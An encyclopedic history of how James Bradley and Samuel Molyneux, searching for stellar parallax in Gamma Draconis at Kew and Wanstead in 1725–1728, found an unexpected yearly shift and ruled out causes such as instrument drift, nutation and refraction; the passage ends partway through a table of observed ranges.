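# James Bradley's discovery of stellar aberration during a search for parallax

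## The dispute over the Earth's motion and the search for parallax before 1725

Stellar aberration is a small yearly change in the apparent direction of every star, caused by the Earth's motion and the finite speed of light. James Bradley (1692–1762), an English clergyman and professor of astronomy at Oxford, discovered it between 1725 and 1728. He and Samuel Molyneux, a wealthy Anglo-Irish politician who built telescopes, were looking for annual parallax, the yearly change in a star's direction that should appear if the Earth changes position by circling the Sun. They found a shift, but it came at the wrong time of year for parallax, and Bradley traced it to the Earth's changing velocity. Histories of astronomy commonly give this as the first direct evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun. Such evidence was still lacking almost two centuries after Copernicus, in large part because of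 the theory that competed with his.

### Two systems with the same planets

Nicolaus Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the Earth turns on its axis once a day and travels round the Sun once a year, as the planets do. In 1588 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe published an alternative in which the Earth stands still, the Sun, Moon and stars circle it, and the planets circle the Sun. The ancient system of Ptolemy, in which everything circled a motionless Earth, lost its standing after 1610, when Galileo's telescope showed Venus passing through phases that only a path round the Sun could explain. By 1651, when the Italian Jesuit Giovanni Battista Riccioli reviewed the controversy in his *Almagestum Novum*, the dispute was between the Copernican and Tychonic systems. Observations of the Sun, Moon and planets could not distinguish the two, as *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (2011)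 explains.

Measurements of the directions of the Sun and planets, however precise, could not distinguish Copernicus's system from Tycho's, because both predict the same directions. Let E be the arrow from the Sun to the Earth, and P the arrow from the Sun to a planet. In Copernicus's system, an observer on the Earth sees the Sun along −E and the planet along P − E. Tycho holds the Earth still, so his Sun must be at −E as seen from the Earth. His planet follows the same path around the Sun as in Copernicus's system, so it is at −E + P, which equals P − E.

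In Copernicus's system, a star keeps a fixed position X relative to the Sun, so the line of sight to it, X − E, shifts slightly over the year as the Earth's position E changes. Tycho centred the sphere of the stars on the Earth, and its daily turning causes no yearly shift.

Until someone observed stellar parallax, astronomers could reasonably favor Tycho's system. Tycho thought the Earth was too heavy and sluggish to move as Copernicus proposed, and there was no good answer to this objection in the physics of his day. Riccioli set out 77 arguments against the Earth's motion. Only two of them concerned religion, according to *Teaching Galileo?* (2011), and he dismissed both.

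### Annual parallax

A star's declination, the celestial counterpart of latitude, is its angular distance north or south of the celestial equator, which is the Earth's equator extended out to the sky. Each star reaches its highest point once a day as it crosses the meridian, the north–south line through the zenith, the point directly overhead. The zenith's declination equals the observer's latitude, so an observer can find a star's declination by measuring how far north or south of the zenith it crosses. The ecliptic is the circle that the Sun appears to follow among the stars over a year. On the Copernican view, it marks the plane of the Earth's orbit.

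The angles involved are very small. A degree contains 60 arcminutes and an arcminute 60 arcseconds, so one arcsecond (1″) is 1/3600 of a degree. Perryman (2012), in *The History of Astrometry*, compares it to a one-euro coin seen from five kilometres away. The unaided eye cannot separate points much less than one arcminute apart.

Parallax is familiar from a thumb held at arm's length, which seems to jump against the background when one eye closes and the other opens. The Earth's orbit does the work of the two eyes. Astronomers define a star's annual parallax as half of its full yearly swing, which is the angle that the Earth–Sun distance would cover for someone looking back from the star. For an angle this small, the parallax in radians is simply the Earth–Sun distance divided by the star's distance. One radian contains 206,265 arcseconds, and so

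parallax in arcseconds = 206,265 ÷ distance of the star in Earth–Sun distances.

*Seeing Earth's Orbit in the Stars* (Timberlake, 2012) gives the same relation in degrees. Under this relation, a star twice as far away has half the parallax. If a full swing of one arcminute had been just too small for Tycho to detect, the parallax would be half that, 30″, and the star would lie 206,265 ÷ 30, or about 6,900, Earth–Sun distances away. That is some 700 times the distance of Saturn, the outermost planet then known, and Tycho arrived at the same multiple.

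He thought the figure absurd, both because it implied so much wasted space and because of how large the stars would have to be. To the naked eye, an ordinary star seems to have a disc about one arcminute wide. At 6,900 Earth–Sun distances, a star that looked that wide would be as wide as the Earth's orbit. A smaller parallax would mean that the stars were even farther away and even larger. Riccioli made the same objection using telescopic measurements. *Riccioli Measures the Stars* (2010) points out that the discs both men measured were spurious, produced by the optics of the eye and the telescope and unrelated to the stars' actual sizes. But neither man knew this, and their argument was a good one given the evidence they had.

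Astronomers could also use the theory to predict the dates on which any given star should stand farthest north and farthest south, even though nobody knew how large the shift would be. They could do this because parallax always displaces a star towards the side of the sky where the Sun is. Over a year, a star at right angles to the ecliptic would trace a small circle, and a star in the ecliptic would move back and forth along a line.

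### What a missing shift could mean

Copernicus held that the stars were too far away for their parallax to be visible. A Tychonic astronomer could reply that there was no parallax to see. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, because the available evidence does not settle what one ought to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes two forms of it.

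Holist underdetermination arises when a prediction fails and the failure does not show which of several joint assumptions is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic account of it in the early twentieth century. He argued that a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with other beliefs about the world and about the instruments. The motion of the Earth alone does not imply that an astronomer will see a star shift. One must also assume that the star is near enough for the size of the Earth's orbit to matter, and that the instrument can detect the angle. When astronomers saw no shift, any of the three assumptions could have been false.

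Blaming a failed prediction on an added assumption, rather than on the theory itself, can be legitimate. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, but that supposed planet did not exist. Astronomers could not tell from the failed predictions alone which explanation was right. A Copernican in 1600 likewise could not tell from the missing parallax alone whether the stars really were too distant to show it or whether their distance was just an excuse for keeping the theory.

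Contrastive underdetermination occurs when rival theories fit all the available observations equally well. In Riccioli's time, the positions of the heavenly bodies favoured neither a resting Earth with the stars not far beyond Saturn nor a moving Earth with the stars hundreds of times farther out. Underdetermination is transient if a later observation can decide between the theories, and permanent if no possible observation can. Everyone who looked for parallax was counting on this case being transient.

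*The Accuracy of Galileo's Observations and the Early Search for Stellar Parallax* calls parallax a "win-win situation" for the Copernicans, because detecting it would have been powerful evidence for them, while failing to detect it proved nothing, since the stars could always be more distant. But each failure implied larger stars, which was a problem for the Copernicans at least as long as people believed the discs they saw around stars were real.

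### Hooke's telescope at Gresham College

Robert Hooke, professor of geometry at Gresham College in London and curator of experiments to the Royal Society, was the first to build a telescope for the purpose. Hooke, in *An Attempt To prove the Motion of the Earth from Observations* (1674), described the measurement as an *experimentum crucis*, a crucial experiment, between the Tychonic and Copernican hypotheses. He conceded that there was reason on both sides, and that without such a test people might trade probable arguments "to the Worlds end". (Duhem later denied that any experiment could be crucial in this sense. One can refute a theory without proving its rival, because there may be a third that nobody has thought of.)

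Hooke first criticized the instruments used in earlier searches. Tycho claimed an accuracy of ten arcseconds and Riccioli one of five, and both reported that they found no parallax. But they had sighted with the naked eye, which Hooke judged unable to distinguish much less than an arcminute, however finely the maker divided the scale. Kepler had guessed at a parallax of 24″ and Riccioli at one of about 10″, and naked-eye observers would have missed an angle of either size. The null results were therefore no evidence against parallax. Hooke also wrote that if he had found no parallax, he would not have thought it absurd to explain this by a vastly larger universe, since God could have made the world "millions of millions of times bigger" and every appearance except parallax would stay the same.

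He chose his star to avoid two sources of error. Air bends starlight that enters it at a slant, by an amount that changes with the weather and the season, and this alone could imitate or hide a shift of a few arcseconds. Light from the zenith does not bend. A telescope pointed straight up also needs no large graduated arc, whose frame would expand in summer and contract in winter. The bright star in the head of the constellation Draco, now called Gamma Draconis, passes within a few arcminutes of the zenith of London. It is also about 75 degrees from the ecliptic, so nearly all of any parallax would appear as a change in declination. Parallax should have put the star farthest north in June and farthest south in December.

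Hooke cut a hole about a foot square through the roof of his lodgings and fixed in it a short upright tube, which held a lens with a focal length of 36 feet. Below the tube, the light travelled through open air, passing through an opening in the floor of the room beneath, to an eyepiece on a table that he had nailed down. He lay on a couch to look up through it. To find the vertical, he used two silk plumb lines hung from the lens mounting, with lead balls that dipped into water to stop them swinging. As the star crossed the field he moved the eyepiece with his left hand and a measuring thread with his right, while an assistant read off the clock and the scale.

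Hooke reported four observations, all from 1669. On 6 July the star crossed 2′12″ north of his zenith mark, and on 9 July it crossed at about the same place. The distance was 2′06″ on 6 August and between 1′48″ and 1′50″ on 21 October. The star had moved south by 22″ to 24″ in three and a half months, in the direction that parallax required. Hooke put the parallax at about 27″ or 30″ but did not show the calculation. If the star swung regularly over the year, with its extremes at the solstices, a shift of 22″ to 24″ between his first and last dates would imply a full swing of 28″ to 31″. He therefore very probably meant the whole swing from June to December. Parallax is now defined as half the full swing, so his figures would place the star some 14,000 to 15,000 Earth–Sun distances away.

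Hooke made the October observation soon after three in the afternoon, with the Sun shining into the room. The star appeared as a tiny white point, far less than 1″ across, which answered the objection that the Copernican system required monstrously large stars. Hooke reckoned that the Earth's orbit is about 200 times as wide as the Sun, so a star is the same size as the Sun if its disc is 1/200 as wide as its full parallactic shift. With a shift of around 30″ and a disc well below 1″, Gamma Draconis could be a reasonable size. He concluded that he had confirmed the Copernican system against both Ptolemy and Tycho.

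Few astronomers accepted Hooke's claim. Timberlake writes that four observations from an unreliable telescope were not very convincing, even though they fitted the expected pattern. Most of the grounds for doubt come from Hooke's own account. At the eyepiece of a 36-foot telescope, one arcminute measures an eighth of an inch, and the whole shift he claimed was a twentieth of an inch. Yet when he returned to the instrument after a day or more, he often found that the plumb lines had moved by over an arcminute, more than twice the effect he was looking for. He blamed the tube on the roof, which bent southwards on warm days. He reset everything before and after each observation and never noticed a drift during one, but readers had only his word that the corrections were good to a few arcseconds. He also didn't observe for a whole year, so he could not show that the star returned to its original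 position. Friends had advised him to repeat the work before printing it, but illness and a broken lens prevented that, and he published in the hope that somebody else would finish it. The shift he saw was certainly not parallax, since Perryman notes that even the nearest stars have parallaxes of only around 1″.

### Opinion by 1725

Others also tried to detect parallax. Hooke and the architect Christopher Wren meant to use the Monument, the hollow column 202 feet high that they had built in the City of London, but passing coaches and carts kept shaking it. John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, hung a lens in a well 120 feet deep at Greenwich in 1679 and recorded two observations. Finnegan's *William and Samuel Molyneux* quotes a 1693 letter in which the mathematician John Wallis wrote that Hooke and Flamsteed had both stopped "before they came to anything of Certainty". Jean Picard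 in France and later Flamsteed recorded shifts of the Pole Star that did not match those expected from parallax. In Paris, Jacques Cassini tried to measure the parallax of Sirius in 1714, and Edmond Halley published a thorough criticism of his results in 1721. In 1718 and 1719, Bradley and his uncle James Pound watched for changes in the spacing of two close pairs of stars but found no parallax.

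Isaac Newton's *Principia* of 1687 derived the motions of the planets from a gravitational pull that grows with mass. On that theory, a very massive Sun cannot swing round a small Earth at rest. Most English astronomers accepted the Earth's orbit on these grounds, before observations had confirmed it. Timberlake judges that the book had left little doubt about the orbit, though whether Newton had really settled the matter is open to argument. Copernicus had explained the missing parallax by saying that the stars were immensely distant, which had looked like an excuse. Newton gave the same explanation but made it part of a working theory, inferring from the distance of the stars that their gravity has no noticeable effect on the solar system.

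Still, nobody had observed anything in the sky that showed the Earth moving around the Sun. Measuring a star's parallax would have shown this and also given the star's distance. In 1725 Molyneux decided to repeat Hooke's observations of the same star, with an instrument "as little liable to the difficulties attending Hooke's method" as he could get.

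## The observations at Kew and Wanstead, 1725 to 1728

Molyneux first planned the work with Bradley's uncle James Pound, whom he consulted between 1722 and 1724. Pound died suddenly in November 1724, and Bradley took his place. Molyneux, then secretary to the Prince of Wales, paid for the project and wrote much of the record. He housed it in Kew House, an old timbered building west of London that his wife had inherited. George Graham, a London clockmaker and former partner of Thomas Tompion, built the telescope and occasionally observed with it.

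Molyneux and Bradley both left accounts of what they did. Molyneux wrote *A description of an instrument set up at Kew in Surrey* in or soon after 1725. Bradley wrote *A Letter from the Reverend Mr. James Bradley Savilian Professor of Astronomy* three years later, after Molyneux's death, and addressed it to Edmond Halley, who had succeeded Flamsteed as Astronomer Royal.

### Graham's telescope at Kew

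The telescope was an early zenith sector, an instrument that hangs nearly vertically and takes its alignment from a plumb line. Bradley postponed describing it, so most of the details come from Molyneux's papers, which Finnegan summarizes. The tube was made of soldered tin, 24 feet long and 4 inches wide, and stood inside a square wooden casing. It weighed about 27 pounds and hung from a chimney inside the house. The observer lay on a couch with his head to the east and looked straight up. The telescope magnified about 65 times, and Gamma Draconis took about two and a half minutes to cross the field of view.

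In Hooke's arrangement, any shift of the building moved the lens and the eyepiece relative to each other. Graham mounted both in a single tube. A plumb line as long as the tube hung beside it from the top, with its weight in water, as Hooke's had been. The line passed a reference mark on the side of the tube near the eyepiece. If the chimney leaned and tilted the tube, the line moved off the mark. The observer could see this through a small magnifying lens and correct the tilt.

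Early in December 1725 the observers set the mark so that the star passed almost exactly through the crossed threads in the eyepiece when the plumb line lay on the mark. Any later change in the star's distance from the zenith would appear as a gap between the star and the thread. They measured the gap with a micrometer, a fine screw that tilted the tube by small known amounts. One turn of the screw tilted the tube by 17″, and its scale was marked in steps of 1″. At the bottom of a 24-foot tube, one arcsecond is about 1/700 of an inch.

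Molyneux wrote that after "very frequent trials" the observers could always adjust the instrument to within half an arcsecond. In a test on 29 December 1725 they reset it ten times in a row, and it never varied by as much as a sixth of an arcsecond. These figures describe how closely they could return the tube to the plumb line. Judging when a flickering star lay exactly on a thread was a separate, larger source of error.

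The telescope could point only very near the zenith. Bradley gave its range as seven or eight arcminutes, while Finnegan gives about 20. Even the larger figure is less than the width of the full Moon. That range was enough for the original plan to observe only Gamma Draconis.

### Gamma Draconis from December 1725 to December 1726

Graham's telescope was in place on 26 November 1725. England still used the Julian calendar, which ran eleven days behind the modern one, so the winter solstice fell on about 10 December. All observation dates here follow that calendar.

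Molyneux and his colleagues first observed Gamma Draconis on 3 December, and again on 5, 11 and 12 December. They found no material difference in its position and had not expected any. Parallax should put the star at its southern limit around the solstice, when its position barely changes. Even if its full yearly range were 30″, as Hooke's figures suggest, it would have moved back north by only about a fifth of an arcsecond by 20 December. More observations that month were therefore unnecessary for the parallax search.

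Bradley was at Kew on 17 December and observed the star anyway. He did so chiefly out of curiosity, as he later wrote to Halley. The star passed a little farther south than before. Molyneux estimated the difference at two or three arcseconds. At first they blamed the measurement, but when Bradley tried again on 20 December the star was farther south still. (The Kew observation book has 21 December. Fisher (2009), in *Conjectures and reputations*, traces the discrepancy to two ways of counting days, from midnight in civil life and from noon in astronomy.)

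They next suspected that part of the instrument had changed. Repeated trials convinced them that it was sound, and they began to record at each observation exactly how far the star had moved. By 13 February 1726 the star was more than one turn of the screw south of the mark. The table compares their record with the motion expected from parallax. The middle column assumes a total yearly range of 30″, and both columns measure from the star's position in early December 1725.

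| Date | Required by parallax | Observed at Kew |
|---|---|---|
| 3–12 December 1725 | At its southern limit, almost still | No material change |
| 17–20 December | No visible change | Moving south |
| 13 February 1726 | About 8″ north | More than 17″ south |
| Early March | About 14″ north, moving north at its fastest | 20″ south, standing still |
| Mid-April | About 23″ north | Starting to return north |
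| Early June | 30″ north, standing still | Back at its December place, moving north |
| September | About 16″ north, moving south at its fastest | Nearly 20″ north, standing still |
| December 1726 | At its southern limit again | Back at its December place |

From March to September the star moved 39″ north. By December 1726 it had returned to where it was a year earlier, once Bradley allowed for precession, a slow turning of the Earth's axis that changes the declinations of the stars.

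A different estimate of the star's distance would change the figures in the middle column but not the dates. Gamma Draconis reached its southern limit in March and its northern limit in September, three months later than parallax required, so a Copernican could not explain the mismatch this time by saying the star was farther away.

A star that swings smoothly through 39″ and back in a year should move fastest midway between its limits, at about 1″ every three days, which matches the rate Bradley reported for June. It should have moved south at the same rate between 3 and 12 December, by about 3″, but the observers noticed no change. Their first measurements of the star were evidently much less precise than half an arcsecond.

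Molyneux had intended to observe the star especially in early December and early June, when parallax would shift it furthest in each direction. The star was in the same place on both dates. If he and Bradley had observed only then, they would have missed its 39″ movement and concluded that it had no detectable parallax. That conclusion would have been correct, because the star's parallax, now given as 0.022″ by the Flamsteed Astronomy Society, was far too small for Graham's instruments to show.

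Observations at Kew continued until 29 December 1727. Finnegan counts 107 measured positions from January 1726 onwards, of which 83 were of Gamma Draconis. The other 24 were of just three stars, including the faint control star Bradley used to test his first idea about the cause.

### Bradley's own instrument at Wanstead

Bradley wanted to know how the movement varied with a star's place in the sky. He could not find this out at Kew, where few stars bright enough to observe well passed within the telescope's range. He also wanted a second instrument to check the first, which he could use whenever he liked. Graham began building him a new zenith sector in March 1727. On 19 August, Molyneux helped to put it up in the house of Pound's widow, Elizabeth, in Wanstead, sixteen miles from Kew on the other side of London.

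The new telescope was 12½ feet long, because Bradley had no convenient place for a longer one. It magnified slightly more than the telescope at Kew and could point much farther from the zenith, but an arcsecond spanned only about half the distance at its lower end. Graham fixed a brass arc to the lower end of the tube, marked in degrees, with the plumb line as its reference for the zenith. A second arc, attached to the wall behind the telescope, held the micrometer. The micrometer's screw pushed the tube along the meridian, while a weight on a cord over a pulley pulled the tube back against the screw.

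The arc of the Wanstead telescope reached 6¼° on each side of the zenith, about a hundred times the range Bradley gave for the Kew telescope. More than 200 stars in Flamsteed's catalogue passed within it. Bradley wrote that a shorter arc would have been enough, but he wanted to include Capella, the only star of the first magnitude (the brightest class) that came so near his zenith.

He also needed stars that he could observe all year. A star that crosses the meridian at midnight in one season crosses it at about noon six months later, when only bright stars are visible through a telescope. Bradley found at least twelve that he could follow through every season, whereas at Kew he and Molyneux had observed their faint control star only in the darker months.

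Bradley trusted the instrument's position to half an arcsecond when it was carefully adjusted, but single observations of a star were less exact. He observed Gamma Draconis more than 70 times in a year, and all but one of the results lay within 2″ of the curve he later calculated for it. The exception, which he had marked as doubtful because of clouds, was less than 3″ off. These errors were small compared with the star's movement of 39″. He thought most of the error came from the trembling of the air, which made the stars "dance to and fro" so that he could not easily tell when they were on the wire. He admitted that the observations agreed with the curve much more closely than he had expected, and that experienced observers might think the agreement too good.

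The star reached its northern limit on about 7 September 1727, the same time of year as before. The Wanstead telescope had a different length and mounting and stood in a different building, so a fault in the Kew instrument could hardly have produced the same movement at Wanstead.

Molyneux seems to have meant to keep both telescopes in use, and wrote of himself and Bradley "comparing note". But he had become a commissioner of the Admiralty in 1727 and had less time for astronomy. In April 1728 he collapsed during a debate in the House of Commons, and he died on 13 April, aged 38. Bradley continued at Wanstead and waited until he had a full year of observations before comparing them and looking again for a cause.

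### The letter to Halley

Different works date Bradley's letter to 1727, 1728 or 1729. The Royal Society's catalogue entry for the *Letter, from James Bradley to Edmond Halley* dates the letter to 1 January 1728 and its reading to the Society to 9 January 1728. Both dates are old style. The legal year in England began on 25 March until 1752, so the reading took place in what is now called January 1729. Fisher records a second reading on 16 January.

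The Society printed the letter in number 406 of its *Philosophical Transactions*. The Online Books Page's *More about James Bradley* lists the issue as the one "for the month of December, 1728", but the letter is later than that, so the issue must have come out after its nominal date. Fisher found no record of exactly when. The issue belongs to a volume for 1727–1728, and the identifier of the digital copy of Bradley's letter contains the year 1727, which cannot be right because the letter reports observations from September 1728.

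Bradley wrote at least three other versions, which survive among his papers in Oxford. One is dated 5 January, and Fisher believes Bradley intended it as the final text. The Society began to hear an earlier version four days later, before he had finished, and printed that version.

Fisher also argues that the published letter, which looks like a straightforward history of the research, is a careful reconstruction. In his view, Bradley designed it to raise his reputation after realizing that the early work at Kew could harm his interests. The observers had set out to confirm a parallax of about 30″, but stars near enough to show such a parallax would also be near enough for their gravity to pose a problem for Newton's theory. The observers then considered explaining the movement by a nodding of the Earth's axis or a distortion of the atmosphere, both of which also conflicted with Newton's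 physics.

Early in 1726, Molyneux went to see Newton, then 83, and told him about the first of these explanations. John Conduitt, the husband of Newton's niece, recalled in 1730 that Molyneux thought the nodding "destroyed entirely the Newtonian system" and broke the news as gently as he could. Newton replied that it might be so, and that there was no arguing against facts and experiments. According to Fisher, Molyneux made the visit without Bradley's or Graham's knowledge.

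Bradley had reason to be careful. Newton had given him a specially bound copy of the latest edition of the *Principia*, and Halley was his mentor. Pound had died without a will, leaving Bradley with no income but his professor's salary. Fisher (2026) writes in *A local star* that patronage remained a key to success in this period, even for someone of Bradley's ability.

Bradley did not mention the visit to Newton or Pound's part in the plan in his letter, and these omissions fit Fisher's argument. He also seems to have tidied the order of events. He wrote that the group soon found a nodding of the Earth's axis to be an insufficient explanation, but he based this on a comparison of two stars at different seasons, which would have taken months. Finnegan reports that Stephen Rigaud, who edited Bradley's papers in 1832, noticed this difficulty. Rigaud also listed a letter of Bradley's from July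 1726 that still discussed the idea.

In the letter, Bradley wrote that he and Molyneux had been looking for parallax and hoped to confirm Hooke's result. He admitted that they distrusted their own measurements, that for a time they had no idea what could cause the movement they observed, and that his first explanations failed. He praised Molyneux and credited the instrument's accuracy chiefly to Graham.

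Molyneux's record supports the letter on the most important observations. In a passage that Finnegan quotes, he too described the star as south of the thread on 17 December, and wrote that they first suspected the mark and only later accepted that the star had moved. He recorded that Bradley considered the observation of 21 December very exact. The two accounts differ slightly on when the surprise came. Molyneux noted at once that the deviation was "directly contrary" to parallax, whereas Bradley mentioned this only after the next observation.

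Molyneux's account is an imperfect check on Bradley's, because the two men worked together and Molyneux revised his description. His passage about 17 December refers to what later observations proved, so he cannot have written all of it at the time. Still, he died before Bradley wrote the letter, so he cannot have shaped his account to fit it. The dates and the direction of the star's movement are therefore well supported, but Bradley is the only source for the claim that he observed on 17 December out of curiosity.

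Bradley has received most of the credit. William IV ordered a dial for the site in 1832, and its inscription, quoted in *History of the Kew Observatory*, names Bradley as the observer and Molyneux only as the man who put up the telescope.

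## How Bradley ruled out other causes and reached his explanation

A star may seem to drift in a telescope because of the observer, the instrument, the air or the Earth. Over three years, Bradley and Molyneux considered at least six causes besides parallax before Bradley settled on the Earth's motion combined with the speed of light. They excluded some by measurement. Bradley dismissed others in a line or two without giving his reasons, though the figures he published are often sufficient to test those causes.

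### Error, drift and daylight

Observational errors should scatter a star's measured positions on both sides of its true position. Gamma Draconis instead moved steadily south for three months. According to Fisher, the group recognized by March 1726 that they were almost certainly watching a new natural phenomenon. But Bradley kept some suspicion of error until he had seen the effect in stars across a wide range of the sky.

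A slow change in the instrument could have made the star appear to move steadily. Bradley answered that the star came back to its old place in December 1726, which he called "a sufficient Proof" that the instrument was not the cause. This argument is weaker than he made it sound, because timber and tin warm and cool with the seasons, and a fault that followed this cycle would also have made the star appear to return after twelve months.

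The control star, 35 Camelopardalis, gave better evidence. It also passes almost overhead, but about twelve hours after Gamma Draconis. A leaning telescope would have made both stars appear to shift the same way. But by Bradley's figures, Gamma Draconis was 39″ farther south in early March than in September, while the control star was 19″ farther north.

Because the two stars crossed twelve hours apart, one usually crossed by day and the other by night. In February 1726 Molyneux noticed that the stars he had observed at night agreed well with one another. He suspected that Gamma Draconis was out of place because of "an extraordinary diurnal refraction in the air", a phrase that Finnegan quotes from the Kew record. Later observations ruled this out because Gamma Draconis was in the same place when it crossed at about noon in early December and at about midnight in early June.

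### The control star and the nodding axis

The Earth's axis points to the celestial pole, so if the axis nods, the pole moves among the stars and their declinations change. Suppose the pole moves through a small angle n. A star on the side towards which it moves gains n in declination, a star on the opposite side loses n, and a star midway between them does not change. The general rule is

change in declination = n × cos θ,

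where θ is the angle, measured around the pole, between the star and the direction of the nod. Astronomers give a star's place around the pole as its right ascension, the celestial counterpart of longitude. Gamma Draconis and 35 Camelopardalis are almost 180° apart in right ascension. A nodding of the axis, or nutation, would therefore move one of them north about as far as it moved the other south, whichever way the axis nodded.

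The control star moved in the direction nutation required, but only about half as far as Gamma Draconis. A nutation that moved Gamma Draconis through 39″ should have moved the control star nearly as far, but Bradley found only 19″. The 20″ discrepancy is about ten times the usual limit of his errors.

The evidence was much weaker at first. The group measured the control star four times between 3 January and 3 February 1726 and once more on 20 February. After that it crossed the meridian in daylight and was too faint to see. Fisher looked for it by day in the summer of 1992, using a small telescope narrowed to one inch, and could not find it. If both stars swung smoothly between their limits, a nutation would have moved the control star by about 11″ between 3 January and 20 February, while it would actually have moved about 5″. The group could not rely much on a difference of 6″, since they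 had missed a 3″ movement of Gamma Draconis in December.

Bradley observed the control star again on 28 September. A nutation should have carried it about 37″ south of its February position by then, but it had moved only about half that distance.

Historians disagree about when the group gave up nutation as an explanation. Fisher argues from the Kew observation book that they must have done so before March 1726. Rigaud, Bradley's editor, thought they did not yet regard the test as complete, because they were still writing about nutation that summer. The small size of the early discrepancy supports Rigaud's view. Finnegan points to a note Bradley made in a rough workbook between 26 November and 2 December 1726, which recorded that the two stars' movements were proportional to their latitudes (their angular distances from the ecliptic). Nutation would not produce that proportion.

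The test ruled out a yearly nutation, or nodding of the Earth's axis, as the sole cause of this movement. It did not rule out other nutations, and Bradley later found one that takes more than eighteen years to complete.

### Molyneux's visit to Newton

Finnegan thinks Molyneux probably went to Newton before the test was finished, some time after 13 February 1726, when the group had only a few measurements of the control star.

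Newton had predicted a nutation. In the third edition of the *Principia*, published that year, he wrote that the Earth's axis nods twice a year but that the motion must be "scarcely perceptible". Gamma Draconis had by then moved more than 17″ and was still moving. If a motion of the axis was responsible, it had a cause that Newton had not allowed for. This is presumably why Molyneux told Newton's relative John Conduitt that the discovery destroyed the Newtonian system.

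The story of the visit comes from Conduitt's *'Miscellanea' (assorted notes and anecdotes concerning Newton)*, which the Newton Project published in 2006. Conduitt wrote these notes after 13 May 1730, when Newton and Molyneux were both dead. Finnegan writes that Conduitt went with Molyneux, but Conduitt's phrase "what Mr Molineux related to me" suggests that he heard about the meeting afterwards.

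Conduitt admired Newton, which may have biased his account of Newton's calm reply. His account of Molyneux's alarm is easier to believe, because Molyneux wrote a letter about nutation in March 1726.

### The plumb line and the air

Bradley wrote that after completing his year of observations at Wanstead, he next considered the plumb line, which defined the zenith from which he measured. If its direction had changed over the year, every star would have seemed to shift by the same amount and in the same direction on the same date. Bradley reported only that this idea "upon Trial proved insufficient", without describing the trial. The control star rules the idea out in any case, since it moved north while Gamma Draconis moved south.

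However, measurements of the two Kew stars alone could not rule out a shift in the plumb line combined with a nodding of the Earth's axis, or nutation. Suppose that between September and March the plumb line shifted both stars 10″ south, while nutation shifted Gamma Draconis 29″ south and the control star 29″ north. Gamma Draconis would end up 39″ south of its September place and the control star 19″ north, as Bradley found. He did not discuss this combination. It would require two unexplained causes that kept in step throughout the year, which is a good reason not to believe it.

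Bradley wrote only that he found "nothing satisfactory" in ordinary refraction, the bending of starlight by the air. Refraction was easy to exclude because its effect on Gamma Draconis was too small. Near the zenith, the point directly overhead, air shifts a star's apparent position by about 1″ for each degree from the zenith. Gamma Draconis passed within a few arcminutes of it, so refraction shifted the star by less than a tenth of an arcsecond. Changes in the weather could not have increased that to the 39″ Bradley observed.

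In 1726 the group had also considered a stranger kind of refraction, which Molyneux described in a passage quoted by Finnegan. They supposed that the Earth travels through a thin resisting medium, which stretches the atmosphere along the direction of travel. Light from overhead would then enter the air at a slant and bend towards the trailing end. The long axis of the atmosphere would turn once a year as the Earth went round the Sun. On 18 June Molyneux wrote that he was setting this down "barely as a probable conjecture", to be examined through further observations.

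Of the rejected ideas, the distorted atmosphere came closest to the truth. Parallax depends on where the Earth is in its orbit, but a distorted atmosphere would have made the shift depend on which way the Earth was moving. This would have changed the timing of the shift by a quarter of a year, which was exactly the discrepancy the group needed to explain. The idea also gave the correct direction for the shift, because rays bent backwards would make a star appear displaced forwards, towards the point the Earth is heading for.

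The historian William Whewell wrote in his nineteenth-century history of the sciences that Bradley and Molyneux considered this idea only "for a moment". Finnegan's dates for it, from March to June 1726, suggest that they took it more seriously. Bradley did not mention it in his letter, unless he meant his line about refraction to cover it, and it is unclear why the group dropped it.

Fisher finds it hard to see how they could have tested the conjecture with two stars, one of which they could not observe by day. He objects on theoretical grounds that, by the reasoning of Newton's *Principia*, a medium with enough resistance to distort the atmosphere would probably make the planets spiral gradually into the Sun. There is also an optical objection, because air bends light so weakly that its layers would have to slope by nearly 20° to shift a star overhead by 20″.

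### The law before the cause

The Kew observations had already given the group a rule for how the shift varied with the date. Bradley stated it in terms of the versed sine, an old trigonometric function equal to one minus the cosine. Let L be the Sun's angular distance from the equinox at which a star reaches one of its limits. The star's distance from that limit is then

half the yearly range × (1 − cos L).

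For Gamma Draconis, half the range is 19.5″. On 13 February 1726 the Sun was about 26° short of the March equinox, so the star should have been 2″ from its southern limit, or 17.5″ south of its December place. The observers had found it a little more than 17″ south.

This rule led Bradley to think that the cause was somehow connected with the equinoxes. His first observations at Wanstead showed that the rule held only for stars near the solstitial colure, the circle that runs through the celestial poles and the Sun's positions at the solstices. Gamma Draconis and 35 Camelopardalis lie close to that circle, but Eta Ursae Majoris, the last star in the tail of the Great Bear, does not, and it was farthest south in mid-January.

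After a few months Bradley had found what he took to be a general law. Each star was farthest south when it crossed his meridian at about six in the morning, and farthest north when it crossed at about six in the evening. All the stars moved south during the part of the year when they crossed by day, and north when they crossed by night. He later found that most stars don't reverse direction at exactly six o'clock, but the rule was a good approximation.

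Bradley could rule out a telescope that tilted one way every morning and the other way every evening. Such a tilt would have produced the same rule, but it would have shifted every star by the same amount, and he could see that the stars moved by different amounts.

The six o'clock rule was a better clue than the equinoxes because it connected the shift with the direction of the Earth's motion. The point in the sky towards which the Earth is travelling crosses the meridian at about six in the morning, and the opposite point crosses at about six in the evening. Bradley did not say whether he noticed this connection at the time.

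He next looked for a rule governing the size of the movement. The ranges of the two Kew stars were in proportion to the sines of their latitudes, a more exact version of what he had noted late in 1726. He suspected that the same proportion might hold for every star. The table compares the ranges predicted by this rule with the yearly ranges in his letter, using modern latitudes and taking the scale from Gamma Draconis.

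| Star | Latitude | Range by the sine rule | Range observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma Draconis | 75° | 39″ | 39″ |
| 35 Camelopardalis | 28° | 19″ | 19″ |
| Capella | 23° | 16″ | about 16″ |
| Alpha Persei | 30° | 20″ | 23″ |
| Eta Ursae Majoris | 54° | 33″ | 36″ |
| Alpha Cassiopeiae | 47° | 29″ | 34″ |

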